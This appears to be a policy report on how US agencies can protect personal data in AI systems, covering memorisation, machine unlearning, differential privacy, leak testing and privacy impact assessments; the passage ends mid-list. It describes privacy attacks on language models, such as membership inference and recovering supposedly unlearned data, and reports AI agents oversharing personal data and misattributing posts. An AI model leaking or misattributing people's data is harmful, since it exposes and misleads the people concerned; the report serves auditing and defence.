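An organisation may collect data for one purpose and later use them to train AI for another. GAO's experts gave the example of health data collected for patient care. A hospital might copy its records into a training set, which a developer might then use to build a product unrelated to the patients' treatment. The experts were also concerned that an organisation could later identify someone who had donated DNA for one study and use the data to predict criminal behaviour.

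GAO doesn't cite a case in which a federal agency did either of these things. Reuse of personal data is much older than AI, as the release of the Massachusetts hospital records shows. AI gives organisations more reason to reuse data, because the same records can help train many models. The people concerned may never find out, which is why the experts listed the lack of notice as a separate risk. They were also concerned about opaque decisions, because people can't object to the use of their data if they don't know that a model relied on it.

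Reuse also makes deletion harder. If an agency deletes a record from its main database, copies may remain in training files, search indexes and chat logs. The agency can find and erase those copies if it has kept track of them. Removing a record that a model has memorised is much harder, because the information is spread across the model's weights, with no separate entry to delete.

The work on memorised books is the best evidence that a model can expose personal data from its training, since it shows that a model can reproduce a text without access to the original file. This work doesn't show that a model retains every record in its training data. Staufer argues that people must find out which facts about a person a model has memorised before they can meaningfully remove that person's data from it.

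### False output about real people

A language model produces likely text, which may not be true. If its training data contain little about a person, it may fill the gaps with details that fit similar people. Staufer notes that models may give a person inaccurate attributes when they have too little context to tell that person from others. People with common names and little public information may therefore be especially exposed to such errors.

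The Hacker News experiment shows how a false answer could harm someone who has no connection with the original data. When the agent named the wrong person, it attributed a stranger's posts to that person. An investigator who acted on all 251 names the agent produced would have pursued the wrong person 25 times. A false match from a facial recognition app could cause similar harm, and much faster, if an officer trusted it during a street stop.

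GAO's experts also included deliberate fakes, such as AI-generated videos of real people, among the risks. Forgery and clerical errors existed long before AI, but AI can produce convincing falsehoods quickly and in large numbers. GAO doesn't say how often these falsehoods harm people in dealings with federal agencies. The harm may be hard to trace, because if an employee copies an invented detail from a chatbot's summary into a case file, the next official to open the file will see it as part of the record.

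## What can protect personal data in AI, and what does it cost in accuracy?

An agency using AI on personal data can often keep the data out of the model and let the software look up a record only when an employee needs it. If a model must be trained on the records, differential privacy can limit how much it reveals about any one person, but language models trained this way have so far been much less accurate than those trained without it. These choices relate to three of the gaps GAO found in OMB's guidance: separating sensitive data, protective tools, and the tradeoff between privacy and performance.

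### Should a model learn the records or look them up?

A benefits agency that wants an assistant to answer caseworkers' questions about claims could fine-tune a model on its case files. Anything the model memorised would then be in its weights, where the agency can't restrict access to one person's information.

The agency could instead leave the files in a database and connect the model to it, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. When a caseworker asks a question, the software checks which files that person may open and searches only those. It then passes the relevant extracts to the model, which writes an answer from them without any change to its weights.

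| | Model trained on the files | Model that consults a database |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one person's file | Anyone who can query the model may extract what it memorised | The agency can check permission for each request |
| Correction and deletion | The agency must retrain the model or try to make it forget | The agency changes the file and any copies |
| Patterns across thousands of files | The model can learn them | The model sees only the extracts it receives |
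| Main remaining danger | Memorised text | Wrong permissions, stored chat logs and answers that share too much |

The software has to check a caseworker's permissions before it searches the files. If it searches every file and relies on the model to withhold records the caseworker isn't allowed to see, one mistake can expose a record. Goel and Gurevych found that AI agents often share too much in everyday tasks, so relying on the model is weak protection.

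Some organisations lack even basic controls. GAO cites 2025 IBM research in which 13 per cent of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97 per cent had no access controls for AI. GAO doesn't give the share of organisations without a breach that lacked these controls, so it's unclear from these numbers how much the controls would have helped.

A database can't replace training when the task is to find patterns, such as the signs of a fraudulent claim. The agency can still store names and Social Security numbers apart from the details the model needs. But the model may need some intimate details to predict accurately, so separation can't remove everything sensitive.

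### Can a model forget what it has learned?

If an agency has trained a model on someone's data, the surest way to remove that data is to retrain the model without it. *Machine unlearning* refers to methods that require less computation and are meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data. Developers want such methods because fully retraining a large language model is generally infeasible, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

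An agency that has only fine-tuned a model can remove a person's data more easily. It can repeat the fine-tuning on the original model without the person's files, if it kept that model and a list of the files it used.

Some unlearning methods add instructions to the user's question or adjust the model's output. They leave the weights unchanged, so the information remains in the model. Other methods train the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text while preserving its other abilities.

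In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five unlearning methods that change a model's weights. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then applied each method to some of the details and tried to recover them.

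After one of the methods was applied, the model typically produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. But the method had hidden the postcodes without erasing them, and the researchers, who could inspect the model's internal calculations, recovered up to 97 per cent of those it was meant to remove. Other methods had similar weaknesses, and Hu and colleagues think a more sophisticated attempt could recover more.

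A contractor who runs the model has that kind of access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights. Members of the public who can only type questions into a chatbot don't, but they may still recover the information with carefully designed prompts. Good scores on normal questions "can create a false sense of security", according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), because they don't show whether such prompts would work.

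A person who asks for deletion may also want proof. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, judged eleven unlearning methods on four things:

- whether the model forgot the data
- whether it kept its other knowledge
- whether outsiders could tell that someone had removed the data
- whether the provider could produce evidence of the removal

No method passed all four tests, and ten of the eleven failed to preserve the model's other knowledge. The test of what outsiders can tell matters because a visible gap in a model's knowledge can reveal that a person's data used to be there and that the person asked to have it removed.

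Tiwary and colleagues designed an addition that greatly improved both the evidence and the concealment. But it still uses the original model to draft answers, and rejects drafts that seem to contain the deleted data. An agency using it could block a person's data from appearing in answers but couldn't honestly claim to have deleted the data.

Their evidence of removal is also limited, because it measures how much less likely the unlearned model is than the original to produce the deleted text. Hu and colleagues recovered postcodes after the same kind of drop in probability. Until the methods improve, an agency should treat unlearning as an extra safeguard and plan to retrain the model if it has to delete data.

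### How does differential privacy work?

Differential privacy limits what a computation can reveal about a person in the first place, so there is less to remove later. It applies to computations that include some randomness. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A computation M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

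The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so if δ is zero, adding a person's data can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely.

The number δ (delta) allows for rare failures of that limit, and it has to be tiny. A draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) gives the example of a program that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's entire record. The program can still satisfy the definition if δ is greater than 1/n.

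A simple count shows how the method works. Suppose an agency wants to publish the number of people in a county who receive a certain benefit. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. The agency can therefore protect each person by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose probability density is:

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

This curve peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. If the true count changes by one, the curve shifts by one, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The published count therefore meets the definition with δ = 0.

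The standard deviation of the noise, a common measure of typical error, is √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14.

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Typical error | As a share of a count of 20 | As a share of a count of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 14.1 | 71% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 7% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 0.14 | 0.7% | 0.0014% |

At ε = 0.1, the noise changes a count by less than 30 about 95 per cent of the time. A true count of 20 could come out as 3 or 41, and about 7 per cent of the time the published count would be negative. For a true count of 10,000, an error of 30 hardly matters. Differential privacy therefore works well for national totals but badly for rare diseases and small towns, where people are often easiest to identify.

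Each new answer weakens the protection. An analyst who asked for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 14 to 1.4. The ε values add up, so the 100 answers together have an ε of 10. An agency has to set a total limit, known as a privacy budget, and stop answering when it runs out.

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions about a group. If an agency's statistics show that most retired miners in a county have lung disease, a reader can guess that a particular retired miner there has it. The reader could guess this just as easily if that miner's record weren't in the data.

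### What should agencies check, according to NIST?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), on 6 March 2025. When OMB issued its two AI memoranda four weeks later, it could easily have directed agencies to the guidelines, but it did not.

NIST wants to help organisations judge the claims of software vendors. A vendor might, for instance, promise that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, as NIST explained when it released the final version. In the draft, Near and Darais arranged the things to check as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on those below it. The main checks are:

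- **The values of ε and δ.** The draft considers an ε of 1 or less strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values up to 20, which may not protect people in any meaningful way.
- **The unit of privacy.** The agency should know whether the guarantee covers everything about a person or only one event.
- **The software.** Small programming errors can break the guarantee, so agencies should use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own.
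- **Accuracy and bias.** The agency should measure how the noise affects the results, especially for small groups.
- **Security and trust.** A thief who steals the original data can ignore the noise altogether.
- **Other releases.** Noise in one publication doesn't protect exact figures that the agency publishes from the same data.

*Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary of the final version by the software vendor Captain Compliance, covers most of the same checks. It adds that NIST encourages organisations to publish their values of ε and δ.

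The unit of privacy is easy to overlook, although Near and Darais consider it more important than ε in many ways. If a veterans' hospital publishes statistics that protect each visit, nobody could tell whether a patient came on a particular Tuesday, but someone might still work out that the patient came 50 times in a year. A guarantee that covers all of a patient's visits would hide this too, but it needs more noise. Both guarantees could have the same ε, so a vendor that quotes only ε hasn't said which one it offers.

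Noise can also be unfair to racial minorities, and an agency that checked only average accuracy would miss this. In the draft's figures by race for one census district in Massachusetts, noise at ε = 1 could reduce the count of American Indians to zero while barely changing the count of white residents. In another example, a model trained with differential privacy to predict people's type of housing was less accurate for racial minorities than for the majority at every ε tested.

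### What do the other tools leave exposed?

**Encryption** scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. It protects the data on a stolen laptop or in an intercepted file. But AI software normally has to decrypt a record before a model can process it, so encryption doesn't stop the model from memorising the record. GAO's experts pointed out that it also doesn't stop a model from inferring someone's illness from their questions.

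**Tokenization** replaces an identifier, such as a Social Security number, with a random stand-in, and the agency stores the list linking the two separately. (These tokens are not the pieces of text that a language model processes.) An agency could train a fraud model on tokenized claims without exposing anyone's number, but the rest of each claim would remain. Details such as a ZIP code and full date of birth could still identify many people, and a caseworker's notes may contain the person's name.

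**Synthetic data** are invented records with the same overall patterns as real ones. The people in them don't exist, but the program that generates them learns from real records and can reveal facts about real people. Near and Darais therefore recommend using differential privacy to generate synthetic data.

An agency could make synthetic data by counting its claimants in each age group, adding noise to the counts and inventing claimants in the resulting proportions. If it counted types of illness separately, the synthetic data would lose any link between age and illness. It could preserve the link by counting every combination of age group and illness, but each count would be smaller, so the noise would distort it more. Synthetic data are therefore most useful when an agency knows in advance which patterns it needs to keep.

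### How much accuracy do language models lose?

To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually use software that calculates how each example would change the model's weights and caps the size of that change. The software then combines the capped changes from many examples and adds random noise. The cap keeps any single example from moving the weights far, and the noise hides most of the effect it does have.

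*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. With 1 billion weights, it was the largest such model with public weights when Google released it, though the Llama model that memorised a Harry Potter novel is 70 times larger. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy: Google's Gemma 3, which is about the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019.

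| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scored 3 to 29 points lower than Gemma 3 on these tests. The largest drop was in recalling facts, probably because many facts appear in only a few documents, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one of them. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma roughly equal to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

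Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google trained VaultGemma on the data it had used for the older Gemma 2 models and shortened the passages to reduce computation. Gemma 3 is a newer design and might have scored higher even if VaultGemma had been trained without the noise. A fairer test would be to train the same model twice, once with the noise and once without.

VaultGemma lost accuracy but showed no sign of having memorised its training text. Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of that text and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some text.

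The formal guarantee is narrower than this result suggests. It protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, rather than a person. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For seven copies together, the limit loosens to an ε of 14, which in the theoretical worst case would allow a probability to change more than a million-fold. An agency with hundreds of pages on each claimant would need a guarantee that covers the whole file.

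A less accurate model can also create a privacy problem. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of claims in a model's writing that were correct. VaultGemma averaged 43.2 per cent on AI topics and 39.5 per cent on science, compared with 51.9 and 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GAO's experts counted inaccurate output among the privacy risks, so a tool that reduces leaks could lead to more false statements about people. The size of that effect is unknown because these tests didn't cover statements about private individuals.

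Few agencies would train a language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune a vendor's model on their own files, and they could use differential privacy for that step alone. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the vendor's original training data unprotected, and that calling such a model "private" can mislead people. But it would protect the agency's own files, which are its main responsibility. Agencies can't use VaultGemma's scores to predict how much accuracy they would lose, because the vendor's model would keep the general abilities it already had.

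The loss of accuracy may be much smaller for simpler tasks. Near and Darais advise that differential privacy works best with simple models and very large datasets, where accuracy can come close to that of a model trained without it. So a basic model that predicts errors in millions of payments is a better candidate than a chatbot fine-tuned on a few thousand medical files.

### What could OMB usefully specify?

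OMB could make it the default for agencies to keep PII in a database with access controls, where a model can look it up, rather than train the model on it. An agency that wanted to train on PII would have to explain in writing why the model needs to learn from it, record which files it used, and keep the original model so that it could retrain. OMB could also state that unlearning alone doesn't count as deletion.

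OMB could refer agencies to NIST's guidelines and require anyone who claims differential privacy to state ε, δ and the unit of privacy. The default unit should be a person. A single value of ε for every agency would be harder to justify, because the right value depends on the data and the task. As Gary Howarth of NIST put it, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." OMB could still ask agencies to explain any value above 1.

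Agencies would also benefit from seeing how others have used differential privacy. In 2025 NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* invited comments on a public database of systems that use it. If NIST builds the database, OMB could ask agencies to add their own systems.

OMB could ask agencies to measure accuracy on their own tasks with and without a privacy protection, and to report the results for small groups as well as the average. A named official would then decide whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable. A few more errors may not matter in a tool that sorts incoming mail, but they could cause people to lose benefits if the tool helps decide disability claims. If the loss is too large, the agency should look for another safeguard, such as keeping the files outside the model, before resorting to training on them unprotected.

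## How can a model be tested for privacy leaks?

An agency can plant invented records in a model's training data and see whether the model repeats them. It can also check whether an outsider could tell whose records the model was trained on, or measure how much training text the model reproduces. These tests can reveal leaks but can't rule them out. They are relevant to two of the gaps GAO found in OMB's guidance, which concern model auditing and privacy metrics.

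GAO's experts pointed out that a realistic test may need sensitive files. The test's results are sensitive too, because a list of people whose patient files the model repeated would show an attacker which patients to ask the model about.

An agency can reduce this danger by running the test on the computers that already hold the files and releasing only the totals. GAO's panel also suggested shared test facilities, like those the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security use, with privacy experts involved.

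### Three tests

**Planted records**, which researchers call canaries, remove much of the need for real data. Before fine-tuning a model, an agency could invent 300 claimants, give each a random nine-digit number, and toss a coin to decide whether each goes into the training files. After training, it would enter the start of each record and check whether the model supplies the number. A single random guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, so a correct answer is strong evidence of memorisation.

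*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that testers can inspect planted records without exposing any real user. They can also insert some records several times to see how repetition affects leakage, which is useful if a claimant's details recur in dozens of letters. Strange records tend to show near-worst-case leakage, while realistic ones better reflect the risk to an ordinary claimant. An agency could plant both, as long as it keeps the invented people out of the system that pays claims.

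**Membership inference** is the attempt to tell whether a model was trained on a particular record, which can itself be sensitive information. If a clinic trained a model only on the files of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's file was included has learned his diagnosis. Models usually find text easier to predict if they have trained on it, so the simplest test measures the probability the model assigns to the record. But standard letters are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. Stronger tests therefore compare "reference models" trained with and without the record to measure how much difference including it makes.

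**Measuring reproduced text** means repeating the test that researchers ran on novels, with samples of the model's own training text.

| Test | Data the tester needs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted records | Invented records, added before training | Ordinary queries can be enough |
| Membership inference | Comparable records known to be in and out of the training data | Usually the probability of each token; the strongest tests also need reference models |
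| Reproduced text | Samples of the training text | Ordinary queries, though token probabilities make the test much cheaper |

Token probabilities save a lot of work because they let a tester calculate the chance of an exact copy directly. Without them, the tester has to prompt the model repeatedly. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of reproducing a passage, a tester who prompts it 1,000 times still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the passage. The tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

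### Turning a test result into a measure of privacy

Suppose a membership test catches 5 per cent of the records that were in the training data and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of those that weren't. The limit that differential privacy sets applies to every possible result, including the test's verdict that a record was included:

0.05 ≤ e^ε × 0.001 + δ

If δ is negligible, e^ε must be at least 50, so:

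ε ≥ ln(0.05 ÷ 0.001) = ln(50) ≈ 3.9

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses this formula and a second one based on the records the test labels as not included, then takes the larger result. Here the second formula gives only about 0.05. A vendor that had promised an ε of 1 would have been wrong, because with an ε of 1 the test could identify at most about 0.27 per cent of the included records.

An agency that looked only at average accuracy would miss the leak. With equal numbers of included and excluded records, this test is right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. But it identifies 50 of every 1,000 included people with very few false alarms. Agencies should therefore ask in their contracts for the share of included records that a test identifies at a fixed, low rate of false alarms.

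The bound of 3.9 also depends on the size of the test. With 10,000 excluded records, a rate of 0.1 per cent means ten false alarms, but a true rate of 0.18 per cent could also produce ten by chance. The bound would then fall to 3.3. With 1,000 excluded records and a single false alarm, the bound could be as low as 2.2.

ε also doesn't measure how often the test would be right when it flags someone as being in the training data. If 1,000 of a county's 100,000 residents were in the data, the test would correctly flag 50 of them and wrongly flag 99 other residents. Someone who already had good reason to suspect that a person was included would learn much more from the same test.

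The formula assumes that the auditor trains the model many times, with and without the record, which few agencies could afford to do for a language model. Researchers have developed versions of the test that plant many records in a single training run, but these need their own statistical corrections.

### How well does membership inference work on language models?

Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data, works poorly on the data used to train a general model from scratch. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text, then attacked them with one of the strongest known methods. The attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the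 attack scores a random record from the training data higher than a random record outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Fine-tuned models are more exposed. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tests an attack that concentrates on the tokens a model is least confident about. The target was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, after all its weights had been fine-tuned on Asclepius, a set of synthetic clinical notes. The attack correctly identified 12.42 per cent of the records used in fine-tuning, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of those that were not. That was more than twice as many correct identifications as the next best method tested. By the formula above, this result implies an ε of at least about 2.5, before allowing for sampling error.

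The difference probably arises because a general model is trained on most documents only a few times among billions, while fine-tuning may go over a small set repeatedly. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own files therefore faces more risk, but it also has the records and access needed to test the model properly. The result may not apply to forms of fine-tuning that use less computing power and change only a small number of added weights.

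Hayes and colleagues also found that success at membership inference has no simple relationship to other measures of privacy, so a low score on one test is a poor reason to skip the others.

### Why a failed attack doesn't prove safety

A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. *UniAud* (2025) compares audits of models with a mathematical guarantee that ε is at most 4. Earlier audits that used only the models' outputs measured an ε of about 1.3, while audits with access to the models' internals measured about 2.2. The true value could be anywhere between the measured figure and 4, so someone relying on the output-only audits could have thought the models far more private than they were.

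The choice of planted records also affects how much leakage a test detects. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used an algorithm to design the records for tests on image classifiers. With one auditing procedure, the measured values of ε were several times higher than in earlier work. The gains were less consistent when the privacy guarantee was strict, because the added noise hid most of what the models had memorised.

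Attacks also improve after a test is over, so a model that passed could later fail even if it hasn't changed. The attack on hard tokens already performs worse than two newer methods on several datasets, according to its inventors.

An agency that buys a model with differential privacy should still test it. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much the model can leak, provided that the software works as designed. A test establishes a minimum for the actual leakage, and if that minimum is above the limit, the software or the claim must be wrong.

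### What can an agency test if it can only send queries?

Agencies often buy access to a model that stays on the vendor's computers. For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires an agency without access to the source code, model or data to use other test methods. The agency can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

The agency can learn little about the vendor's original training data from queries alone, because it doesn't know what the data contained. Even if the model recites someone's address, the agency may be unable to tell whether the model memorised it or found it on the web. If the model recites nothing, the agency learns even less about the training data.

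The agency can learn much more about its own data. If a vendor will fine-tune a model on agency files, the agency can add invented records to the files before handing them over, then later ask the model for those records. It shouldn't tell the vendor which records are invented, since the vendor could block them from appearing in answers. OMB's M-25-21 similarly recommends checking that vendors haven't trained their models on the test data.

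Planted records can also show what happens to queries after an employee sends them. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher put two million tracking tokens and fake credentials into prompts for various AI services, according to *Un chercheur sème 2 millions de « canaris » dans la chaîne d'approvisionnement*. Many of the companies that host models or pass requests to them were recording or stealing data in breach of privacy policies. An agency could use the same method to check a vendor's promise not to keep its data, but the test would miss a vendor that stored the data and never used it.

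To test an assistant that looks up records, the agency can put an invented file in a restricted folder and ask about it from an account without permission to open it. *ContextLeak* covers systems that give the model private examples along with each question. The auditor swaps one example for a planted record in half the trials, then guesses from the answers which trials contained it. If the guesses are right only half the time, the auditor has found no leak.

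Agents also need testing on ordinary tasks, because they often share too much even when nobody is attacking them. GAO's experts warned that red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually focus on security and may miss subtler privacy problems.

### What does NIST offer?

Marisol Cruz Cain, the GAO director responsible for the audit, said in July 2026 that the government lacked guidance on auditing AI models for privacy. MeriTalk reported that GAO was trying to find out whether NIST or another agency would publish "an evaluation model" for checking whether a model contains sensitive information and protects it properly. NIST does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026.

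NIST has published several documents that could support a method for testing models for privacy leaks. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, lists privacy among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI includes privacy attacks, such as reconstructing training data.

NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the damage. (It calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) Testers can use the taxonomy to decide which attacks to try, but they still need to know how many records to test and what result is acceptable. NIST describes the draft as a common language for later standards and practice guides, so a test method could follow.

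The Privacy Framework is a tool for managing an organisation, and NIST (2026) released version 1.1 on 8 December. The draft grouped privacy work under five functions: identify, govern, control, communicate and protect (Jones Day, *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI*, 2025). An organisation compares its current practices with its goals and works on the gaps. It could use the framework to decide who should order a leak test, but would have to find the test elsewhere. NIST is still preparing guidance on how to implement the new version, according to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1*.

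France went further on 7 December, when its data protection authority, CNIL, and three other public bodies released PANAME, free software for testing whether models leak personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). PANAME runs membership inference and tries to reconstruct data, either through queries or with full access to a model, and then produces a report. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* reports that about 30 companies tried it before release. Its makers warn that a clean result can't rule out a leak. The code is open, so US agencies could try it while they wait for NIST.

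Standard tests for agents may take longer. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has drafted a list of 25 privacy risks from agents and aims to have benchmarks based on it in 2027, according to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). GAO's experts wanted NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop standard privacy metrics. They also wanted the government to subsidise outside auditors.

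### What could a contract require?

GAO noted that agencies could write standard privacy metrics into contracts. Until such metrics exist, an agency could ask for four measures, depending on what it is buying:

- **For a model trained on agency files:** the share of planted records that testers recover, listed by how often each record appeared in the training data.
- **For the same model:** the share of included records that a membership test catches at 0.1 per cent false alarms, with the number of records tested and the margin of error.
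- **For any model whose training text is available for testing:** the share of sampled passages it reproduces, with the length of the passages and the number of attempts.
- **For an assistant or agent:** the share of realistic tasks in which it discloses something it shouldn't, next to the share it completes. An agent that does nothing leaks nothing, so neither figure is enough alone.

The contract should also specify how many records to plant. If the model reveals none of 300 planted records, the true leak rate for similar records could still be about 1 per cent. For a model trained on a million files, one per person, that rate would expose 10,000 people.

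An agency would be unwise to leave the testing to the vendor. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises OMB's December 2025 memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own AI for bias. A vendor has just as much reason to choose an easy privacy test. The contract could give the agency or an independent auditor the right to run the tests and to access token probabilities for them.

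It should also require new tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the agency changes the files and tools the model can access. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that in surveys by the news site VentureBeat, roughly 42 to 52 per cent of companies that test AI before release had launched a product in the previous year that passed and later failed in use. Those failures were of all kinds, but privacy protections can also pass a test and fail later. For example, a setting that keeps data out of training is worthless if a later training job doesn't apply it.

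## What should agencies tell the public about AI and personal data?

When an agency uses AI on people's records, those people should be able to find out which records the agency uses, what the AI infers from them, who else can see the data and what choices they have. The best place for the details is the privacy impact assessment (PIA), because agencies must already write one and usually publish it. But OMB wrote its instructions for PIAs in 2003 and 2016, before agencies used chatbots. Better instructions would help with three of the gaps GAO found: AI-specific PIAs, public understanding and consent, and clear privacy rules for AI that agencies build themselves.

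### When does an agency need a PIA, and what goes in it?

An agency must conduct a PIA before it develops or buys a system that handles identifiable information about the public, and update the assessment when new privacy risks arise. In M-03-22, OMB (2003) gives nine examples of changes that create such risks. Several apply well to AI, including adding health or financial details to a collection and using new technology that significantly changes how a system manages personal information.

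An agency doesn't need a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for a system that holds information only about government staff and contractors, or for a minor change that creates no new privacy risk. Occasional searches of a commercial database don't require one either, but AI makes that exception harder to apply. If an AI agent searches the web for every benefit claimant, each search is a one-off query. Together, the searches could add as much outside data to the agency's files as buying a database, which requires a PIA.

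OMB lists seven subjects that every PIA must cover, including what information the agency will collect and how it will secure that information. The agency must also state what choices it made because of the assessment. OMB expects PIAs for major systems to analyze the alternatives and give the reasons for the final design, but it accepts a checklist for simple databases.

OMB's 2003 definition of identifiable information is too narrow for AI. Details that identify someone only in combination count if the agency "intends to identify specific individuals" with them, but a model can reveal who someone is without the agency intending it. Circular A-130, which the White House posted in 2016, uses the broader term personally identifiable information (PII) and covers PII that an agency creates as well as PII it collects. A model's guess about a claimant's health would therefore count, which an official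 who worked only from the 2003 text could miss.

In the circular, OMB also calls the PIA a "living document" that agencies must update whenever the privacy risks change. They must write it in plain language and post it online, unless that would raise security concerns or reveal classified or sensitive information.

High-impact AI needs an AI impact assessment as well, under OMB's M-25-21. The two documents overlap, but they do different jobs.

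| | PIA | AI impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Personal information in a system | High-impact AI |
| When the agency starts or finishes it | Starts when development begins | Finishes before deployment |
| Main subject | How the agency handles information | Whether the AI suits its purpose, and whom it could harm |
| Who checks it | The chief information officer or another official, who must not have bought the system or conducted the PIA | Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the AI |
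| Publication | Required, with exceptions | Not required |

The last row matters most to the public because an agency could thoroughly analyse an AI system's effects on privacy in its AI impact assessment and never publish the analysis.

### A model that sorts disability claims

Suppose an agency trains a model on 200,000 past disability claims and uses it to sort new ones. Claims that look strong go into a fast queue, and the rest wait for a fuller review. Staff still make every decision, so the agency might conclude that the AI isn't a principal basis for those decisions and skip the AI impact assessment. The agency would still need a privacy impact assessment (PIA), because the system handles medical files. The PIA could then be the only detailed public account of the model.

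The table shows what an ordinary PIA might record under OMB's headings, and what the agency should add because it uses AI.

| Subject | Ordinary entry | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information collected | Claim forms, medical records and work history | Which past claims trained the model, and what it infers about claimants |
| Reason and intended use | To decide who qualifies for benefits | To train a model and to sort claims |
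| Sharing | Doctors, reviewers and contractors | Whether a vendor can see or keep the files, the scores or the model |
| Choice | Claimants must provide the records to receive benefits | Whether they can keep their files out of training |
| Security | Encryption and staff log-ins | Who can query the model, and what leak tests found |
| System of records | The existing notice for claims files | Whether that notice covers training, and whether staff can look up scores by name |

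Training data affect people the model will never assess. Someone whose claim closed in 2016 may have no further contact with the agency, but the model could still have memorised part of their file. The agency should therefore state in its privacy impact assessment (PIA) whose claims it used and from which years.

Inferences are easy to leave out of a PIA because, under OMB's 2003 list, agencies describe the information they will collect. The model might learn that a certain combination of prescriptions suggests alcohol dependence. The agency would then be creating information about the claimant that it had not collected. It should state in the PIA whether staff can see such inferences and whether the claimant's file will include them.

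In its privacy impact assessment (PIA), an agency should tell the public how long it keeps personal files and that a model may retain parts of them after they are deleted. It should also say when it would retrain the model without the deleted files.

When agencies describe **vendor access**, they should cover more than the original files. A vendor that hosts the model may also hold staff questions, the model's answers and copies kept for troubleshooting.

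Agencies should give retesting its own entry, with the date of the last leak test, a summary of the results and the changes that would require a new test. GAO's experts wanted agencies to repeat privacy impact assessments whenever new risks appear. An agency can publish totals without naming the claimants whose details leaked.

GSA's published PIA for its AI assistant, USAi, already partly does this, because it covers the AI's answers as well as what users enter. But USAi is a general assistant, while the disability model would learn from the medical files of one vulnerable group, so the model's PIA would need much more detail on training and inferences.

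### How did OMB try to update its instructions?

On 30 January 2024, OMB published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) asking the public how to improve PIAs, with comments due by 1 April. Its 11 questions covered most of the problems above. OMB asked about the risks of training and evaluating AI, the inferences AI makes, consent, and the use of AI to re-identify people. It also asked how agencies could avoid duplicating work between PIAs and AI impact assessments, and what they should disclose about data they buy.

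In EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), the advocacy group urged OMB to make agencies:

- complete every required PIA and publish it promptly
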